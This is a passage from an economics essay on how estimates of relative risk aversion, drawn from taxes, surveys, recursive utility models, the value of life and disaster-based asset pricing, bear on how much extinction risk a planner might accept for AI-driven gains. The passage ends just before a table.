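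Equal sacrifice is hard to defend as a description of how governments set taxes. Legislators also worry about whether high taxes discourage work, and they respond to voters and lobbyists. The method overestimates γ if they want rich people to sacrifice more utility than poor people, and underestimates it if they keep top rates low to protect incentives. Equal sacrifice also conflicts with the AI models' principle of maximising total utility. Leaving incentives aside, a planner following that principle would equalise everyone's income at any γ above zero, and so wouldn't use an equal-sacrifice tax.

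*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp et al., 2018) surveyed about 200 economists who had written on how governments should compare costs and benefits at different dates. The median recommended γ was 1, but some values well above 1 raised the average to 1.35. The answers reflect ethical views about what the present owes the future as well as readings of the evidence, and many of the experts will have drawn on the same studies. The survey therefore reports professional opinion and shouldn't count as a further measurement of how fast the value of extra consumption falls.

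In *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, Acland and Greenberg pooled existing estimates in a meta-analysis to find a value governments could use to discount future benefits and to give more weight to benefits that go to poorer people. Pooling reduces random error, but if the estimates measure different attitudes, their average may not describe any one attitude well.

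HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) sets out how British government departments should judge spending proposals. The Treasury revised it twice in 2026. Until the second revision, in October, the accompanying *Green Book supplementary guidance* used a γ of 1 for discounting, which, with expected growth of 2 percent, contributed 2 percentage points to the 3.5 percent discount rate. But the government used a γ of 1.3 to weight benefits by income, so a pound for someone with half the typical income counted as about £2.50 instead of the £2 that a γ of 1 would give.

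In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended replacing both numbers with 1.25. They gave a plausible range of 1 to 1.5 and recommended a standard discount rate of 3 percent. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, announced that the government has since lowered the headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. Freeman and Groom raised γ but lowered expected growth, so the cut doesn't reflect a lower γ. Their final rate also takes account of bond yields, expert opinion and project risk. Groom also co-wrote the 2018 estimates, so the recommendation is not fully independent of them.

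In the United States, the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to analysing regulations, allowed agencies to give more weight to benefits for poorer people, using a γ of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which doesn't specify a γ.

### Using judgments about inequality for a gamble on extinction

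Official values have one advantage over private choices, because the decision about AI is also made for a whole society. Freeman and Groom describe their parameters as public valuations, which need not match anyone's private preferences. They accept evidence from taxes, wellbeing surveys and experts, but don't treat any of it as decisive.

One argument for applying views about inequality to risk starts from the economist John Harsanyi's proposal to judge a society as though one had an equal chance of being anyone in it. On this view, a society where half the people are rich and half are poor is equivalent to an even chance of being rich or poor, so someone who accepts it should use the same γ for inequality and risk.

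But people may also object to inequality because they think helping the worst off matters more, even when the gain in wellbeing is the same. A γ of 1.5 inferred from taxes might then combine log utility with extra concern for the poor. Putting the whole 1.5 into the AI formula would treat that concern as a limit on how good life can become.

The extra concern can enter the calculation separately from γ. In the one-off gamble under log utility, life today scores 6 and life with 55 times the consumption scores 10, so the acceptable risk is 40 percent. A planner who gives priority to people who are badly off might add up the square roots of these scores instead, which lowers the acceptable risk to 23 percent. For infinite consumption, however, this planner would still accept any risk short of certainty. If the same concern raised γ to 1.5 instead, utility would be bounded and the acceptable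 risk could never exceed 25 percent. Two planners with similar views about inequality today could therefore accept very different risks for a singularity.

Official values of γ are also hard to apply to a decision as large as a gamble between extinction and a many-fold rise in consumption, because departments use them to compare projects that change the national economy only slightly. For very large, transformational projects, Freeman and Groom recommend a full analysis of welfare instead of a standard discount rate, and the gamble is an extreme example of such a decision. A γ of 1.25 is a reasonable starting point, but neither the surveys nor the tax schedules cover the levels of consumption at which the difference between 1 and 1.25 matters most.

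## Separating attitudes to risk from attitudes to time

Corrected estimates of γ from choices about risk are around 1 in economics journals, while those from saving are around 3. CRRA utility allows only one value of γ, so a planner who uses it has to ignore some of the evidence.

Climate economists face the same problem. A higher γ makes a planner more afraid of a climate disaster, which is a reason to act now, but less willing to sacrifice for richer descendants, which is a reason to wait. *Recursive intergenerational utility in global climate risk modeling* (2020) separates the two attitudes in a small numerical model. Greater aversion to risk raises the best energy tax, while greater reluctance to shift consumption between dates acts like a higher discount rate, as long as the risk isn't too great.

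Larger climate models now also use separate parameters for risk and time. One is DSICE, described in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which adds economic shocks and irreversible climate tipping points to a standard model of the climate and the economy. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), separating the parameters changes the best carbon tax only when the model includes random shocks, but the change can then be large. The models of AI and extinction by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner still use a single γ. Extinction is also harder to handle than a climate disaster that makes people poorer but leaves them alive.

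### The Epstein–Zin recursion

The usual way to separate the two attitudes comes from work by Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin in 1989 and by Philippe Weil at about the same time. It values a life, or a society's future, one year at a time:

V = [(1 − β)·c^(1−σ) + β·M^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

M = [E(V_next^(1−γ))]^(1/(1−γ))

V is the value of everything from this year onwards, expressed as a level of consumption, so someone who will always consume c has a V of c. V_next is the same quantity a year later, which may be uncertain, and E is the probability-weighted average over its possible values. M is the certain value that is as good as this gamble. β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future.

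In this formula γ describes only aversion to risk. A new parameter, σ (sigma), describes reluctance to let consumption vary over time, and 1/σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. If σ equals γ, the formula ranks every choice as ordinary CRRA utility does. (When either parameter is exactly 1, a geometric average replaces the corresponding power formula.)

Suppose a person consumes 1 this year and then, with equal probability, either 1 in every later year or 10 in every later year. The uncertain future is worth as much as consuming 3.16 a year for certain if γ = 1, and 1.82 if γ = 2. σ determines how much a better future makes up for a poorer present. If this year and the future have equal weight, then at γ = 1 the two together are worth 1.78 with σ = 1, but only 1.52 with σ = 2. At γ = 2 they are worth 1.35 and 1.29.

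Under the recursion, people also care when they learn the outcome. With γ = 2 and σ = 1, the prospect is worth 1.35 if the person finds out next year and 1.52 if they find out now. They would give up 11 percent of their consumption every year to know immediately, even though they couldn't do anything with the information. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki argue in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (2014) that economists should check the size of this premium before choosing parameters, and that the literature had largely neglected to do so.

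People with γ above σ want to know early how a risk will turn out, while people with γ below σ would rather wait. Córdoba and Ripoll (2013), in *Beyond Expected Utility in the Economics of Health and Longevity*, think that most people would rather wait when the risk is death. They cite studies in which many people at risk of Huntington's disease, which is incurable, preferred not to take a genetic test. Financial studies usually suggest that people prefer to know early, so Córdoba and Ripoll conclude that people are more averse to financial risks than to risks of death. But the people who avoided the test mentioned losing hope and having to live as a patient. Dread of that kind is bad in itself, and it could explain their choice whatever their γ and σ.

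### Why extinction breaks the formula

Suppose everyone dies with probability δ, and death has a value of zero, the same as consuming nothing for ever. If V is the value of the future to survivors and γ is below 1, the certainty equivalent is

M = (1 − δ)^(1/(1−γ)) · V

The table shows how much of the future's value remains at two levels of risk.

| γ | Value left at a 10% risk | Value left at a 0.1% risk |
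|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.998 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.995 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.990 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 1, M is a geometric average, which is zero if any of its values is zero. Any risk of extinction is then as bad as certain extinction. The same is true of an individual's risk of death, so a person with these preferences would find crossing the road, which carries some risk of death, as bad as dying.

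Researchers who study household saving usually want γ well above 1, and they avoid the zero by leaving the death term out of the average. Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance*, point out that this amounts to giving death an infinitely high value. At γ = 2, a 10 percent risk of death then multiplies the value of the future by 1/0.9, or 1.11, so the risk makes people better off in the model. A planner using this version would welcome extinction, though the flaw may look harmless in a study of pensions, where nobody chooses their own risk of dying.

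### Keeping risk aversion below one

One solution is to accept that γ is below 1 when the risk is death. Córdoba and Ripoll (2017), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life*, argue that Epstein–Zin preferences with γ below 1 fit the evidence on the value of life better than expected utility does. These preferences allow σ to stay above 1, as most macroeconomists assume, without making the value of life infinite.

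Their 2013 version sets σ at 1.25, assigns death a value of zero, and chooses γ to match the American VSL. A VSL of $4.5 million gives γ = 0.57, and $9 million gives 0.74. A γ of 0.85 would imply a VSL of about $36 million, well above their range of estimates. They also fitted ordinary CRRA utility to the $4.5 million figure, which made life worth less than death for anyone consuming less than $2,000 a year, and so in 41 of 144 countries. Their own utility function gives life a positive value in every country.

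They also prefer their model because wage studies find that the VSL is higher relative to income in poorer countries, whereas CRRA utility predicts the opposite. In their model, the VSL is proportional to income if people live equally long, but extra survival is worth more relative to income where lives are short. The estimated ratio of VSL to income is 153 in Zimbabwe and 105 in Luxembourg. The evidence for the cross-country pattern depends heavily on three Indian studies, though American studies show a similar pattern.

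For the AI gamble these preferences are very permissive. If success immediately multiplies consumption by x, and death has a value of zero, the risk cutoff is

1 − x^(−(1−γ))

and σ drops out. For a tenfold gain, plain arithmetic gives 63 percent at γ = 0.57 and 45 percent at γ = 0.74. Part of the reason is that a year of life is worth only 1/(1 − γ) years of consumption here, or 2.3 and 3.8. Matching v = 6 requires γ = 5/6, which lowers the cutoff to 32 percent, still above the 28 percent for log utility. For infinite consumption it is 100 percent in all three cases. The same cutoffs follow from the sixth-root utility function implied by the US transport department's rule for updating its VSL.

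Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour had also combined γ below 1 with σ above 1 in a 2013 paper. *A Comment on Two Recent Contributions on the Value of Life* (2016) shows that this combination fails for people who age. With realistic death rates, the only solution to the recursion is a value of zero, whatever people consume. After the last year anybody could live, the value is certain to be zero, and with σ above 1 a certain zero next year makes this year's value zero too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to birth.

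Hugonnier and his co-authors avoided the problem by assuming that people never age, so their risk of death stays low. With Córdoba and Ripoll's parameters, this works only while annual mortality is below about 5 percent, which people exceed in old age. The life-cycle version of the model adds a health variable that keeps planned consumption from soaring late in life. Bommier and colleagues object that, when σ is above 1, this variable makes better health reduce welfare.

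Unlike a person, humanity doesn't age, so constant risk is a more reasonable assumption for a civilisation. The permitted risk is still small. With σ = 3, as saving behaviour suggests, γ = 5/6, to match v = 6, and β = 0.97, the future is worth nothing if the annual risk of extinction permanently exceeds 0.25 percent, a quarter of Jones's illustrative risk from AI.

Another way to avoid the zero solution is to lower σ. *Recursive Preferences and the Value of Life. Theory and Application to Epidemics* (2024) finds that preferences of this kind, in which attitudes don't change when all consumption doubles, need both γ and σ to be below 1. That contradicts the evidence from saving. Anyone who adopts these preferences because they work well at low incomes also assumes that gains from consumption have no upper limit.

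### Giving death a value above zero

A planner who wants γ above 1 can instead treat death as equivalent to living for ever at a low level of consumption, d. At γ = 2, v is 6 only if d is a seventh of today's average consumption. In the one-off gamble, the highest acceptable extinction risk for immediate infinite consumption is then 1/7, as with CRRA utility. The drawback is also the same, since the formula implies that many poor people would be better off dead.

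In exchange, the planner can use different numbers for risk and time. In Jones's growth model, where AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent at a discount rate of 2 percent, a future with steady growth g is worth as much as constant consumption of

[1 + (σ − 1)·g/r]^(1/(σ−1))

times today's level. At σ = 2 this is 2 without AI and 6 with it. The acceptable risk at γ = 2 is therefore (1/2 − 1/6)/(7 − 1/6), or 4.9 percent, which is Jones's own figure. Repeating the calculation for other combinations, with d adjusted each time to keep v at 6 for constant consumption, gives these cutoffs:

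| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 36% | 14% | 9% |
| γ = 2 | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right is ordinary CRRA utility. If γ is 2 or more, the planner is cautious whatever σ is. At γ = 1, the attitude to time matters a lot, because most of the gains from faster growth arrive late and a high σ gives them little weight. The combination closest to the corrected estimates, γ = 1 for risk and σ = 3 for time, gives 9 percent, a quarter of the figure for log utility, which has the same aversion to risk.

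The results for a singularity are less reassuring. At γ = 1 and σ = 3, the planner would accept any extinction risk short of certainty for infinite consumption that arrives immediately. If the risk is immediate but the infinite consumption arrives a year later, the planner would accept at most an 18 percent risk, because no amount of later consumption can make up for one ordinary year. If both are a year away, the planner would again accept any risk short of certainty. It is hard to see why a year's delay in either should matter so much.

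### Dominated choices and risk-sensitive preferences

Epstein–Zin preferences can also recommend options that are worse in every possible outcome. Bommier and colleagues give the example of a person who must divide a sum of money between this year and next without knowing whether they will survive. Suppose the person has 100 to spend, earns no interest and is not impatient. They should spend everything now if they are sure to die, and save 50 if they are sure to live. Saving more than 50 is therefore worse than saving 50 whether or not they survive.

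With γ = 0.5, σ = 2 and death at zero, a person saves 67 for next year if their chance of survival is 50 percent, and 91 if it is only 10 percent. In the formula, a low chance of survival has the same effect as low consumption next year, and a person with a high σ saves more to make up for it.

In *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017) worked out which recursive preferences never lead to such mistakes. They require monotonicity, which means that a person never picks one option when another would turn out better whatever happened. Epstein–Zin preferences are monotone only when σ equals γ, which is CRRA utility, or when σ is 1, so the combination of γ = 1 and σ = 3 that produced the 9 percent cutoff violates monotonicity.

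They found that only "risk-sensitive" preferences, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1995, combine monotonicity with separate attitudes to risk and time in this framework. The recursion is

U = (1 − β)·u(c) − (β/k)·log E[e^(−k·U_next)]

Here u(c) is the utility of a year's consumption, U is wellbeing over the rest of a life, and k measures extra aversion to risk. A positive k gives more weight to outcomes in which life goes badly, and as k approaches zero the formula becomes ordinary expected utility. As with expected utility, setting the value of death to zero changes no choices, and evidence on the VSL can determine how much better it is to be alive than dead.

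Bommier and colleagues used these preferences to study how people save over their lives. If life is better than death, someone more averse to risk will spend more while young, leave more to their heirs and buy fewer annuities, which pay only while the owner is alive, because these choices make an early death less bad. If the model wrongly treats death as better than life, all these effects reverse. Their full model can explain why people buy so few annuities while matching observed wealth and investment in shares. It also includes annuity prices above the fair level and a wish to leave bequests, both of which also discourage people from buying annuities.

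Applying the formula to the one-off AI gamble changes the result for log utility. If u(c) is logarithmic and v stays at 6, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption is

1/(1 + k·v)

which is 63 percent at k = 0.1, 25 percent at k = 0.5 and 14 percent at k = 1. The yearly utility of consumption still has no ceiling, but the planner no longer accepts every gamble. Log utility leads to a 100 percent cutoff only if the planner is also neutral towards risks to lifetime wellbeing. The life-satisfaction surveys that support a γ near 1 don't test that second assumption, because they compare incomes and not gambles.

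For smaller gains, a little extra risk aversion makes less difference. At k = 0.1, a 55-fold rise in consumption justifies a risk of 35 percent, compared with 40 percent under plain log utility. The 2024 working paper on epidemics applies risk-sensitive preferences to a planner who must trade consumption against deaths in a pandemic, which is closer to the AI problem than household saving is. A value of k estimated from saving or annuities would describe how people treat risks to their own lives, and a planner might want a different value for risks to humanity.

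### One chance of everyone dying

This leaves open whether society should mind a shared risk of death more than separate risks with the same expected number of deaths. Jones's planner doesn't, though Jones concedes that many people would. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) also treats the two equally. Its discount rate for social welfare is the individual death rate plus the extinction risk minus the birth rate, so a percentage point of extinction risk counts as much as a percentage point of individual death risk. *How to value a person’s life* defends the principle that the badness of deaths is proportional to their number.

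A planner can depart from this by applying risk aversion to society's total wellbeing. Suppose that total is proportional to population. If a tenth of the population is certain to die, 0.90 of the value remains. With a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, the prospect is worth only 0.81 of the original value at γ = 0.5, as in the earlier table. The planner therefore considers that chance as bad as the certain death of 19 percent of the population.

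Such a planner would sacrifice 15 percent of people, chosen by lottery, to remove a 10 percent chance of extinction. Each person's risk of dying would rise from 10 to 15 percent, so everyone would object if they cared only about their own survival. The policy is easier to defend if people also care whether anyone outlives them, a concern that the VSL leaves out.

A simpler reason to treat extinction as worse, which doesn't require any special aversion to risk, is that a population can recover from losing a tenth of its members but not from extinction. Jones's model leaves this out because births stay proportional to the number of people alive, so losing a tenth of the population now means a tenth fewer people in every later generation.

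The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson offer an evolutionary explanation for the fear of shared risks in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2009). Two hypothetical lineages would each grow by 40 percent a year if nobody died. In the first, each member has a separate 25 percent chance of dying every year. In the second, a drought kills half the members in half of all years. The expected death rate is the same, but the first lineage grows by 5 percent a year. The second multiplies by 1.4 in a good year and 0.7 in a bad one, so over the long run it shrinks by about 1 percent a year. After a century, the first is about 130 times its original size, while the second has typically shrunk to a little over a third.

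Natural selection should therefore favour people who avoid shared dangers more than separate ones. This may explain why a risk of extinction seems worse than separate risks with the same expected number of deaths, but it doesn't show that a planner ought to agree. A planner also can't simply adopt the evolutionary measure of success, the average logarithm of the population's growth factor. Extinction makes that factor zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Every policy with any chance of extinction would therefore get the same score, and the planner couldn't prefer a 1 percent risk to a 50 percent one.

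## Evidence from asset prices and rare disasters

Finance studies tend to find a higher γ than other studies of choice, even after corrections for selective publication. Many start from the fact that stocks have paid far more over the long run than safe government debt. Either investors dislike risk intensely, or they fear rare disasters.

### The equity premium puzzle

The equity premium is the average extra return on stocks over safe assets such as short-term government bills. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro 2006) puts it at about 7 percentage points a year for the G7 countries. In Barro's longest samples, some of which begin in 1880, stocks returned an average of 7.1 percent a year after inflation, while bills lost 0.1 percent.

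In the standard CRRA model, the premium on a claim to the whole economy's output is γ times the variance of growth. The standard deviation of annual growth in rich countries since the 1950s has been roughly 2 percentage points, so the variance is roughly 0.0004. With γ = 4, the predicted premium is 0.16 percentage points. A premium of 7 points would require a γ of 175, and someone with that γ would turn down a coin flip between losing 1 percent of their consumption and becoming infinitely rich. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott drew attention to this mismatch in 1985, and economists call it the equity premium puzzle.

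The predicted interest rate is also far too high. At γ = 4, people who expect to be richer later have little reason to save, so bills would have to pay 12.7 percent a year after inflation to attract them. Actual bills have paid less than 2 percent.

### How rare collapses raise the premium

In 1988 Thomas Rietz proposed that investors fear a collapse on the scale of the Great Depression. Stocks lose value in a collapse, just when people most need the money, so investors require higher returns from stocks in ordinary years.

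Suppose there is a probability p each year that consumption and the value of stocks both fall by a fraction b, while bills keep their value. Stockholders lose p × b a year on average. But people are poorer after a collapse, so each dollar is worth (1 − b)^(−γ) times as much to them, and compensating stockholders takes p·b·(1 − b)^(−γ). Part of this, p·b, only replaces their average loss. The rest is the premium:

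disaster premium = p·b·((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)

With a 1.7 percent annual chance of a 40 percent loss, stockholders lose 0.68 percent a year on average. At γ = 2, a dollar is worth about 2.8 times as much after the loss as before it, so the premium is 0.68 × (2.8 − 1), or 1.2 percentage points. The table gives the premium, in percentage points, for other values of γ and other losses.

| γ | 29% loss | 40% loss | 60% loss |
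|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 38.8 |

At γ = 4, raising the loss from 40 to 60 percent multiplies the premium by more than eight, so estimates of γ depend heavily on a few of the worst collapses in history.

### Estimates from historical disasters

Barro supported Rietz's idea by counting economic collapses in 35 countries over the twentieth century. He found 60 falls of at least 15 percent in output per person, which implies a 1.7 percent chance of such a fall per country per year. The average fall was 29 percent. Output per person fell 31 percent in the United States during the Depression, and 64 percent in both Germany and Greece around the Second World War.

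Using all these falls and γ = 4, Barro gets a premium of 3.6 percentage points. This assumes that governments partly default on their bills in 40 percent of disasters, usually through inflation. Including company debt, which magnifies shareholders' gains and losses, raises the premium to 5.4 points. This premium drops to 2.4 points at γ = 3, and matching the full 7 points requires a γ of 4.3. Fear of collapse also makes people want safe savings, which lowers the predicted return on bills at γ = 4 from 12.7 to 3.5 percent.

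The same premium is consistent with very different values of γ, depending on how large and how frequent disasters are. Barro calculates that γ would have to be 3.3 if every collapse halved output, but 10 if every collapse cut it by a quarter. In the table, a γ of 4 gives a premium of 4.6 points for a 40 percent loss, but if such losses were twice as common, a γ of 2.9 would give the same premium.

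Barro and José Ursúa extended the record in 2008 with new data on consumption, which is closer than output to what the theory requires. They counted any fall of 10 percent or more as a disaster and found that disasters began in about 3.5 percent of years, with an average loss of a little over 20 percent. Their model needed a γ of about 3.5.

In *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (2011), Barro and Tao Jin estimated γ from the whole distribution of disaster sizes. They found that severe disasters roughly follow a fourth-power rule, so a collapse that leaves people with a quarter of their consumption is about 16 times rarer than one that leaves them with half. At γ = 4, a dollar is also 16 times as valuable in the worse collapse. The two effects cancel, so ever-worse collapses add to the premium without limit. A finite premium therefore requires a γ below about 4. To match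 a premium of 5 points, before the effect of company debt, Barro and Jin estimated a γ close to 3, with a 95 percent range of 2 to 4.

If γ is 3, a planner would be very cautious about AI and, with v = 6, would accept at most a 1-in-13 chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. But the range of 2 to 4 for γ depends on the assumption that fear of disasters explains the equity premium.

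### The value of preventing disasters

In a 2009 paper, Barro calculated that society would give up about 20 percent of output every year to eliminate rare disasters, compared with about 1.5 percent to eliminate ordinary economic fluctuations.

The 20 percent figure adds little evidence for a high γ, because a simple calculation with CRRA utility gives similar figures when γ is low. Suppose consumption grows at 2.5 percent a year, people discount future utility by 3 percent a year, and each year carries a 1.7 percent chance of permanently losing 40 percent of consumption. People would then give up 25 percent of consumption to remove the risk at γ = 1, 21 percent at γ = 2 or 3, and 26 percent at γ = 4. A higher γ makes each collapse worse, but it also makes people care less about losses that come after they have grown richer.

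In *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes* (2013), Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang inferred the frequency and size of shocks from stock returns, interest rates and economic data, instead of counting historical disasters. With a γ of about 3, they found that people would accept a permanent tax of roughly half their consumption to eliminate all the shocks, but only about 7 percent to prevent losses larger than 15 percent. Most of the benefit in their model therefore comes from preventing frequent, smaller losses.

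Ian Martin and Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that when society faces several possible catastrophes, it can be right to leave one alone even if preventing it would pass a cost–benefit test by itself. Suppose γ = 2 and society would permanently give up 20 percent of its consumption to remove either of two threats, while removing each one costs 18 percent. Removing both is worth 33 percent rather than 40, and costs almost as much. Society gains the equivalent of 2.5 percent of consumption by removing one threat but only 0.9 percent by removing both, so it should remove only one. Under log utility, the two decisions would be independent. A higher γ links them because giving up 18 percent lowers utility more when society has already given up 18 percent.

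These calculations count lost consumption but not deaths. Martin and Pindyck added deaths in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021), using the VSL to convert lives lost into an equally bad fall in consumption. They estimated that people would give up 10 percent or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. A simple calculation with v = 6 implies that the death of 5 percent of the population is about as bad as a permanent fall in everyone's consumption of 23 percent at γ = 2, or 26 percent under log utility. So γ matters little for this conversion when the death toll is small. But at γ = 2, the same conversion makes extinction equivalent to living on a seventh of today's consumption, which is the implausible threshold for a worthwhile life in Jones's calibration.

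### Objections to the disaster explanation

Gillman, Kejak and Pakos point out that Rietz and Barro both assume a constant probability of disaster. Fear of disaster can then explain a high average return on stocks, but not why their prices swing so much more than the economy does. Xavier Gabaix addressed this by letting the damage that a disaster would do to each asset vary over time, and Jessica Wachter by letting the probability of disaster vary. In both models, stock prices can fall sharply because investors become more afraid, even if no disaster follows. But nobody can observe these fears directly, so the models are hard to test. Gabaix assumed that γ was 4 and Wachter that it was 3, and both showed that prices could be consistent with these values.

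Christian Julliard and Anisha Ghosh concluded in a 2012 paper that rare events probably don't explain the equity premium. They found that the recorded disasters are too small to explain it unless such disasters happen every 6 to 10 years. And if disasters were as common and severe as the explanation requires, a historical sample would usually contain enough of them that the premium wouldn't look puzzling.

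Much of this disagreement is about timing. Most disasters last several years, but Barro's main model compresses each one into a single moment. With γ = 4, a sudden 40 percent loss contributes about eight times as much to the premium as four separate 12 percent losses that together leave people equally poor. Barro checked this by letting each period last three to five years and measuring losses against normal growth, and got a slightly higher premium. But in that check the whole collapse still happens in one step. If people can instead tell after the first bad year that a collapse is coming, stock prices may drop at once, before most of the damage happens.

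Emi Nakamura and co-authors, including Barro and Ursúa, modelled this gradual process in 2013. They found that countries typically recover about half of the lost consumption, which makes the premium much smaller than in simpler models. To explain why stocks crash when a disaster begins, they also had to assume that people readily shift consumption between dates. That assumption conflicts with most evidence from saving, but the recursive preferences described earlier allow it without lowering γ.

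Other explanations of the premium do not involve disasters at all, and they imply different things about γ:

- People may get used to their standard of living and fear falling below it. Their aversion to risk then rises in recessions, even if the value of consumption falls slowly over long periods.
- Small but lasting changes in growth may worry investors more than brief recessions. A well-known model by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron uses a γ of 10 to explain the premium this way.
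- Investors who check their portfolios often may demand a premium because of loss aversion, whatever their γ.
- Many people own no stocks. If stockholders' consumption is riskier than the national average, a lower γ can explain the premium.

If rare disasters explain asset prices, those prices fit a γ of about 3. But that explanation may be wrong or incomplete, so asset prices don't rule out log utility.

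### Why extinction drops out of the equity premium

Even a reliable estimate of γ from disasters would be based on losses that investors survive. In the disaster formula with γ = 4, a 99 percent fall in consumption makes a dollar 100 million times as valuable, and the value rises without limit as the loss approaches 100 percent. But an asset that pays only after extinction is worth nothing today, however high γ is, because nobody would be left to use the money.

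A higher risk of extinction reduces the value of all future payments due on the same date by the same proportion. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show that the ratio between the prices of two such payments depends only on futures in which money still matters. So if the annual risk of extinction rose by one percentage point, investors would demand returns about one point higher on both stocks and bonds, and the equity premium would stay the same. Economists could use the premium to infer how much people fear becoming poorer, but not how much they value being alive.

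Asset prices are also a poor guide to the value of enormous gains. As Barro notes, booms matter much less for asset prices than equally large disasters, because extra money is worth less to people who are already richer. Suppose there were a 0.1 percent annual chance that consumption and stocks would both rise to 55 times their present level. The reasoning behind the disaster formula gives a premium of 5.3 percentage points at γ = 1 and 5.4 points at γ = 2. Investors could hardly tell these premiums apart in noisy data, yet in the one-off gamble with v = 6, the extinction risk worth accepting for that gain is 40 percent at γ = 1 and 14 percent at γ = 2.

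### Interest rates and expectations about AI

Unlike the equity premium, interest rates respond to extinction risk. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected AI either to cause explosive growth or to kill everyone would save less, so long-term interest rates would rise. With impatience of 1 percent and growth of 30 percent a year, the Ramsey rule gives a real interest rate of 31 percent under log utility (γ = 1) and 61 percent at γ = 2. Extinction risk acts like extra impatience, so each percentage point of annual risk adds about one point to the rate at any γ.

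Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries' inflation-adjusted interest rates with professional forecasts and found that rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth. In the online post that preceded their paper, they observed that 30- to 50-year interest rates were low and concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away, or else that markets were badly underestimating it.

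Andrews and Farboodi looked for changes in these expectations around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US government bond yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields should have risen if investors had taken those releases as a sign of faster growth or greater danger.

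In a simple model with γ = 2, each release would have reduced either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and such abundance that money no longer matters. The second figure is twice the first because γ is 2. If γ were 1, the same fall in yields would correspond to a 0.098-point reduction in expected growth, so investors' expectations of AI can't be inferred from yields unless γ is known. Andrews and Farboodi also found that the price of ordinary government bonds changed relative to inflation-linked ones. In their model, a change in the probability of extreme outcomes wouldn't have that effect, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

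Bond yields can also fall when investors expect AI to speed up growth, if the gains go to only some people. In Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), different households own different assets. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the equity premium exceeds 20 percent. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates rise because households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives so that they can control more of its labour afterwards. Expected growth alone doesn't determine which way interest rates move.

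### Stock prices and the fear of displacement

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, adapt the disaster approach to rare booms. They infer from technology companies' spending plans that a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. With γ = 3, they calculate that the possibility of further booms raises the equity premium by about 3 percentage points but the safe interest rate by only half a point. Expected growth of about 7 percent a year would normally raise the rate much more, but uncertainty about whether the booms will happen makes people want more safe savings.

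AI could also be a disaster for most investors while the economy booms. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) considers a "singularity" that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves ordinary investors' share of it, leaving them 25 percent poorer. AI stocks rise in this event, so investors would pay extra for them as partial insurance. Investors cannot insure themselves fully because most of the gains go to private AI companies whose shares they cannot buy. An AI system wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns in the preface that one of its propositions, about households blocking AI development, is incorrect as written. The main valuation figures follow from the model's equations.

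With γ = 4 and a 1 percent annual chance of a singularity, AI stocks cost 26.5 times their annual dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other stocks. If a fifth of singularities caused extinction, AI stocks would be worth less as insurance, and their price relative to dividends would be 1.7 times that of other stocks instead of twice.

Chen assumes a value for γ, which could not be estimated from the price gap between AI stocks and other stocks because the gap changes little with γ. If the calculation is repeated without extinction risk, AI stocks are 1.9 times as expensive as other stocks at γ = 1 and 1.8 times at γ = 2, compared with 2.0 times at γ = 4. With a lower γ, investors pay less for insurance against becoming poorer, which lowers the relative price of AI stocks. But they also discount distant dividends less, which raises it, because AI stocks pay more of their dividends in the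 distant future.

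## Utility functions with other shapes

The estimates of γ from wages, saving, surveys and asset prices describe people at roughly today's incomes, but the result for a singularity depends on what γ becomes as consumption grows without limit. Under CRRA utility, the estimates apply to a singularity only because γ is assumed never to change. *Bounding risk aversion* (2026) argues that there is no general reason to expect γ to be constant. If γ varies with income, a person has no single γ to estimate, and data on their choices can at best put bounds on its values.

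### When γ changes at high consumption

Suppose γ is 2 up to five times today's consumption and 1 beyond that. If life today scores 6, utility is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c, up to c = 5

u(c) = 6.8 + 0.2·log(c/5), beyond c = 5

The factor 0.2 makes marginal utility the same on both sides of the join. The table gives the acceptable extinction risk in the one-off gamble.

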